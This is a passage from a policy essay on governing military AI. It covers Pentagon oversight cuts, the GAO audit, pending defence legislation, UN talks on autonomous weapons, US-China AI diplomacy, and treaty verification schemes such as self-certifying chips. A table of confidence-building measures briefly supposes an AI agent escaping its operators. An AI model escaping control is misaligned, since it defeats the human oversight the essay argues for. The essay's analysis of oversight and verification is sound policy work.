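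The doctrine does not cancel the directive, so a fully autonomous weapon would still need the senior reviews the directive requires, or a waiver. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The same revision also expanded the guidance on avoiding civilian harm. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

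### Who is left to apply the rules

Rules of this kind depend on testers, lawyers and analysts. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by another two-thirds.

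The armed services run most tests themselves, so these cuts do not cancel them. But the office approves test plans and sends Congress its own judgement of the results. It now has half the staff for the same list of programmes, so each person has twice as many to follow, just as AI is making testing harder.

The cuts to civilian protection staff were even deeper. In 2022 the Pentagon had adopted a plan to study past strikes, help commanders avoid similar mistakes and respond when civilians were hurt. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with about 30 people. Hegseth moved to close the programme in 2025, and news reports in 2026 said it had lost roughly nine tenths of its staff of about 200. Congress had established the centre by statute, so he could not abolish it on his own authority, but it could still be left with almost no staff. Supporters of a binding law would therefore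 need Congress to pay for the staff as well as write the rules.

The fullest audit of the Pentagon's AI rules is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February. The small office that oversees their responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished by April. A council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the GAO that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

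The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, among them systems that recognise targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Six had identified risks in using their system in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

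The first answer may be good news, since a team that looks for risks ought to find some, but the other two are more worrying. Still, ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The principles are in a memorandum rather than a binding instruction, so a team that departs from them has not necessarily broken a rule. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

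Some of the weaknesses have nothing to do with AI. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), an earlier GAO audit of how the Pentagon tests weapons in general found that the department's policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design changes. The audit made 13 recommendations.

From 8 September 2026, the Pentagon also requires a person to review and approve any AI-written change to software functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must keep a record of the models they used. These are specific, checkable duties like those civilian regulators impose, and the Pentagon adopted them without any outside law requiring it to. However, they govern how people write software and don't cover how officers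 choose targets.

Supporters of the exemption can fairly say that none of these audits shows an AI system killing the wrong people because someone skipped a check. But outsiders probably wouldn't hear of such a case, since the test results are mostly secret. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the internal system has real rules but too few people, and that the department's leaders can shrink it further whenever they like.

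### What Congress has enacted and what it has only proposed

The authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives a review under Directive 3000.09. LawAI, a legal research institute, also highlights the act's framework for assessing AI models, its security requirements for the AI systems the Pentagon buys, and its creation of a steering committee to prepare for more advanced AI. These provisions mostly require the Pentagon to study, plan and report, and they forbid very little.

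The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go much further, turning the directive's review process into law and defining what human judgement requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also set testing standards, create a central record of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

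The draft also encourages the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons and AI. That may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Another Democrat, Mark Kelly, contributed provisions on human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

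The House passed its own version of the defence policy bill on 22 July. It would create a programme to track and fix AI failures and security flaws across the department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The committee version also had a framework for deploying new models quickly (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The programme and the framework are compatible if a report of a serious flaw can halt a deployment.

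None of this was law by 4 December 2026. In July the Senate had failed to open debate on its version. On 3 December the majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step on a large bill that might include the defence act, according to Richman (2026), *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear which AI provisions remained.

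If Congress enacted the rules, neither Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board nor a new president could remove them, because only Congress can repeal a statute. Some lawmakers have tried to protect existing policy in a similar way. One bill before the U.S. Congress refers to the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so that later Pentagon edits would not change the bill's meaning.

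A statute would still depend mostly on the Pentagon to apply it and on Congress to hold hearings or withhold money. It might help a few people hurt at American test ranges by giving them a mandatory rule to cite in court, but not the families of civilians killed in a strike abroad.

### Does rivalry cause the exemption?

Competition over military AI cannot have created the older rules, because they came first. The American combat exception dates from 1946, the Council of Europe's defence exclusion from 1949 and *Feres* from 1950. The EU's founding treaty of 1957 let members protect their essential security interests in the arms trade. Earlier rivalries, including the Cold War, may have helped shape some of these rules.

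It is harder to tell whether military rivalry caused the exemptions in recent AI laws, because legislators wrote them while the competition was under way. Still, rivalry doesn't seem to have been necessary. Ireland, which has a small army and no rival in military AI, has the same exemption under the AI Act as France. Governments had long guarded their control over defence in EU law, and they would probably have done so in the AI Act even if China had no AI programme.

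It is more plausible that rivalry now blocks reform and weakens internal checks, and some of the evidence comes from officials themselves. Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in January 2026 that staff and committee cycles lasting months or years were "unacceptable", and gave the race as a reason to accept more risk from imperfect AI. The new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a reason for full autonomy. These statements show how officials justify moving faster, but not that they would have kept the checks if China had been slower.

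Other evidence points to different causes. Hegseth said the cuts at the testing office would save money. The council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office, and officials told the GAO that its organisers had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The Trump administration has also loosened rules on civilian AI and cut staff in many departments that have no military rival. When Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July, their leader objected to its cost and to the president's military actions against Iran, so the delay had little to do with the bill's AI rules.

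Congress's actions are evidence against a strong version of the claim that rivalry prevents regulation. A Republican-led committee voted for binding limits on autonomous weapons while both parties saw China as the main competitor. Rivalry can even help regulation pass if the regulation hurts the rival. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to include in the same defence package three measures against Chinese access to advanced chips and chip-making tools.

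The final text of the defence act should help settle how far rivalry blocks reform. If negotiators drop the testing standards after the Pentagon warns that such standards would let China catch up, that would be fairly direct evidence that rivalry was the reason. Dropping them to save money or to pass the bill before the new Congress meets would not be evidence of this.

Waiver rates could show whether rivalry weakens the internal checks. Suppose the Pentagon waived the senior review for 10 of 40 autonomous weapons designed mainly for a war with China, but for only 2 of 40 similar weapons designed for other purposes. That difference would suggest that competition with China was weakening the check, especially if the gap widened after reports of Chinese progress. Equal rates would point to a general dislike of reviews. The public may never see these figures, but since the 2026 act the defence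 committees should receive notice of each waiver and could make the comparison themselves.

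## Whether rivals can agree on limits

Domestic law mostly leaves military AI to the armed forces, and a government that fears falling behind has little reason to tighten its own rules alone. An agreement between rival states could restrain both at once. As of early December 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with military AI, and the United States and Russia had just voted against negotiating one on autonomous weapons. But the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

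### The case for trying

Rivals have agreed to limit weapons without trusting each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points to nuclear treaties that restricted missile defences, cut warheads and eliminated whole classes of missile. Both sides lose from an accidental war, so each can gain from a deal with an enemy. States have also banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States, China and Russia all joined it, although none gave up much by doing so.

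Inspection can reduce the need for trust. In the stag-hunt example, a government that valued lone restraint at 1 had to be more than 50% sure that its rival would also show restraint. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to raise that value to 1.9, the government would need to be only a little over 9% sure.

Inspection can work even if each side would gain by cheating undetected. Suppose racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 2, and that a side caught cheating in time for its rival to respond ends up in a mutual race. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average. Restraint is worth more when *d* is above one half, so inspectors can miss almost half of all cheating if they catch the rest in time.

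Sceptics doubt that anyone could detect forbidden software even half the time. Fujimoto and Benz concede that private companies lead the development of AI, that small laboratories can advance it, and that it may change completely while diplomats negotiate. They also accept that it may be too early for arms control proper. Even weapons that inspectors know how to count have been unrestricted since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired.

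The leading powers also have the least reason to accept limits. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept restrictions on it. A weaker country may suspect that a limit would make the leader's advantage permanent.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). By then 76 states supported starting treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's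 *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

In early October Washington proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners wanted the work finished in one year. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. A year earlier the committee had approved a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)). Such resolutions do not oblige any state to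 negotiate.

China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that this ambiguity is deliberate. As long as the United States and Russia are blocking a treaty, China can support one in principle without having to accept any limits.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but CCW decisions need consensus, so a single government can block them. The parties instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief,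 called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts now have to develop an instrument, not just its elements, but it doesn't require any army to change a weapon or stop buying one. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, and it would leave out most military AI. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Those rules would not cover software that plans campaigns, breaks into networks or sorts intelligence.

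The 163 states could negotiate a treaty in a forum that does not require consensus. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and many armies gave them up. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European states that border Russia have recently left it because they fear an attack. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might still slow the spread of these weapons to smaller countries, but it would do much less to restrain the rivalry between the United States and China.

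### Declarations without duties

Other diplomacy on military AI has produced voluntary statements. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit.

| Statement | Who supported it | Notable absences | What supporters said they would do |
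|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | Develop and use military AI responsibly |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China and Russia | Review weapons legally, test them, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China | Keep humans involved and assess risks |
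| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China | Follow 20 principles on human responsibility, testing and training |

None of these statements is legally binding or provides for inspections. The ICRC saw the Hague summit as evidence of an appetite for political action. Support from the two leading AI powers, which matters most for the rivalry, has since shrunk. The United States and China both backed the first REAIM text, only the United States backed the second, and neither backed the third.

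*General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) records two broader resolutions. One arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI and passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States against. The other called for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control in 2022, so the vote is weak evidence of which governments would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

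### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no way to verify compliance. Their statement left open how far AI could shape that decision, for example by judging whether an incoming attack is real. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had much reason to hand the decision to a machine.

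In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them to exchange views and open the channel, but not to limit any system. The announcements are nearly identical, but the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue". Before the summit Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

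On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

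Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions only keeping AI under human control, without referring to armed forces. Until the governments publish an agreed text, Bessent's version is best read as one side's description of the conversation. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session planned for November.

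### What an inspector could check

Suppose the United States and China did agree that no drone may fire unless an officer approves the shot. Inspectors would have to work through several steps:

1. **Find the computing power.** Sales records from the few makers of advanced chips give a rough count, and the power lines and cooling equipment at a data centre suggest how much it can do.
2. **Find the weapons.** Drones appear at parades, bases and test ranges. Wreckage from a war can reveal their chips and sensors.
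3. **Watch them operate.** In an exercise, observers can see how many drones fly together and what they do when someone jams their radio links. A drone that picks a new target while jammed probably does not need an officer's approval.
4. **Examine the software.** The same drone might wait for approval in one mode and fire by itself in another, and only the software would show that the second mode exists.
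5. **Make sure nothing changes.** An army could install the forbidden mode over a data link an hour after the inspectors leave.

The first three steps rely on what satellites, spies or invited observers can see. The last two need access that armed forces would be very reluctant to give. An inspector who could run a targeting program on thousands of pictures would learn which disguises fool it. A copy of the program would be even more useful, because the inspector's own army could use it.

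Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem and solved it with a narrow measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. The reading identified the missile and revealed little else. AI has no equivalent measurement. Some researchers try to predict a model's behavior from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

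### Chips that report on themselves

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that each carry a second, "guarantee" processor inside a sealed enclosure. This processor can certify what the chip has done or will do in a way that others can check. For example, it might certify that the chip took no part in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing the data or the finished model. It could also block forbidden work, and the device is supposed to disable itself if someone tampers with it.

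Rivals would first need a design that they both trusted. Existing security chips might contain hidden weaknesses, and Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the countries design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If that failed, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Each side could also build the enclosures that protect the other's chips. They advise against having each side build the other's guarantee processors, because one side could hide a flaw that lets it restrict the other's chips.

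Inspectors would then watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Examining one in every 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000. The chance falls to about 10% for a batch of 100 and rises to about 95% for a batch of 3,000. Sampling would therefore protect well against a secret training run that needs thousands of chips, but poorly against theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system. To address this, Aarne and Petrie add other safeguards, such as assigning chips to customers at random and having intelligence agencies look for cheats.

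Another weakness is that a state could stockpile chips made before the scheme began, or secretly make new ones without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie want a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres to make this harder, but they accept that small amounts of computing power would probably escape the scheme. They think this is tolerable because the system is meant for the most powerful models.

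It is a bigger problem for military AI, because software that recognises vehicles takes little computing power to train and can run on a small chip in a drone. The proposal would therefore be better for enforcing a limit on giant training runs than a rule about who approves a drone strike. Armed forces would also have to open their secret data centres to a device that a rival helped to design, and trust that nobody could use it to spy on them or switch off their computers in a war. A working version could still be valuable if Washington and Beijing came to fear each other's largest models more than each other's drones.

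### Measures that need less trust

Governments can also try to prevent misunderstandings without limiting any weapon, through steps that diplomats call confidence-building measures. CNAS, the think tank that warned about autonomous vessels in crises, proposed several in 2021. One was a set of rules for encounters between autonomous systems, based on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

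| Measure | Earlier example | Possible use for military AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Warn a rival that a drone has strayed or an AI agent has escaped | The rival may not answer or believe the message |
| Notice of tests | US–Soviet agreement to announce long-range missile launches, 1988 | Keep a rival from mistaking a drone-swarm trial for an attack | It covers trials outdoors, not software tests in a laboratory |
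| Marking autonomous vehicles | Flags and navigation lights on ships | Tell a captain that nobody is aboard the approaching boat | Anyone can fake a mark |
| Shared testing standards | American officials' public account of electronic locks on nuclear weapons, 1962 | Reduce malfunctions on both sides | Nobody can easily check that a rival follows them |

A hotline can help even when the caller might be lying. Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American ship, and Washington thinks a deliberate attack and a malfunction are equally likely. Beijing would call to apologise after 90% of malfunctions, but also after 50% of deliberate attacks, to gain time. A call would then lower the chance of an attack from 50% to about 36%, and the absence of a call would raise it to about 83%. An unreliable hotline could therefore make a crisis worse, because Washington could take silence as a sign of an attack.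 This is a concern for the US-China hotline because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The new channel would also need people who know when to use it. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying the other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The United States has no such federal requirement, and California's law sends incident reports to a state office. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An army would be much less willing to report the failure of a secret system.

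Agreements to give notice of tests depend less on honesty, because radar and satellites can show whether a trial takes place when and where the army announced it. Shared testing standards don't require a trustworthy partner either, because a state that adopts a good standard gets safer weapons even if its rival ignores the standard. But detailed advice on reliability could also make the rival's weapons more effective, so governments are likely to share general methods and keep test results to themselves.

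Marking uncrewed vehicles is harder to recommend. It would help a captain decide whether an odd manoeuvre is a threat or a software fault, but he would also know that he could seize the vehicle without capturing anyone. The Chinese navy took an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it within days. In wartime, neither side could rely on the other's marks.

These measures ease the part of a security dilemma that comes from mistakes. A government that gets advance notice of a swarm trial does not have to plan for the worst when it sees the swarm, and a quick explanation of an accident makes retaliation less likely. The measures do not change what either side gains from better drones, so a government that wanted a lead would still want one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited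 results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China objected, but the two presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later.
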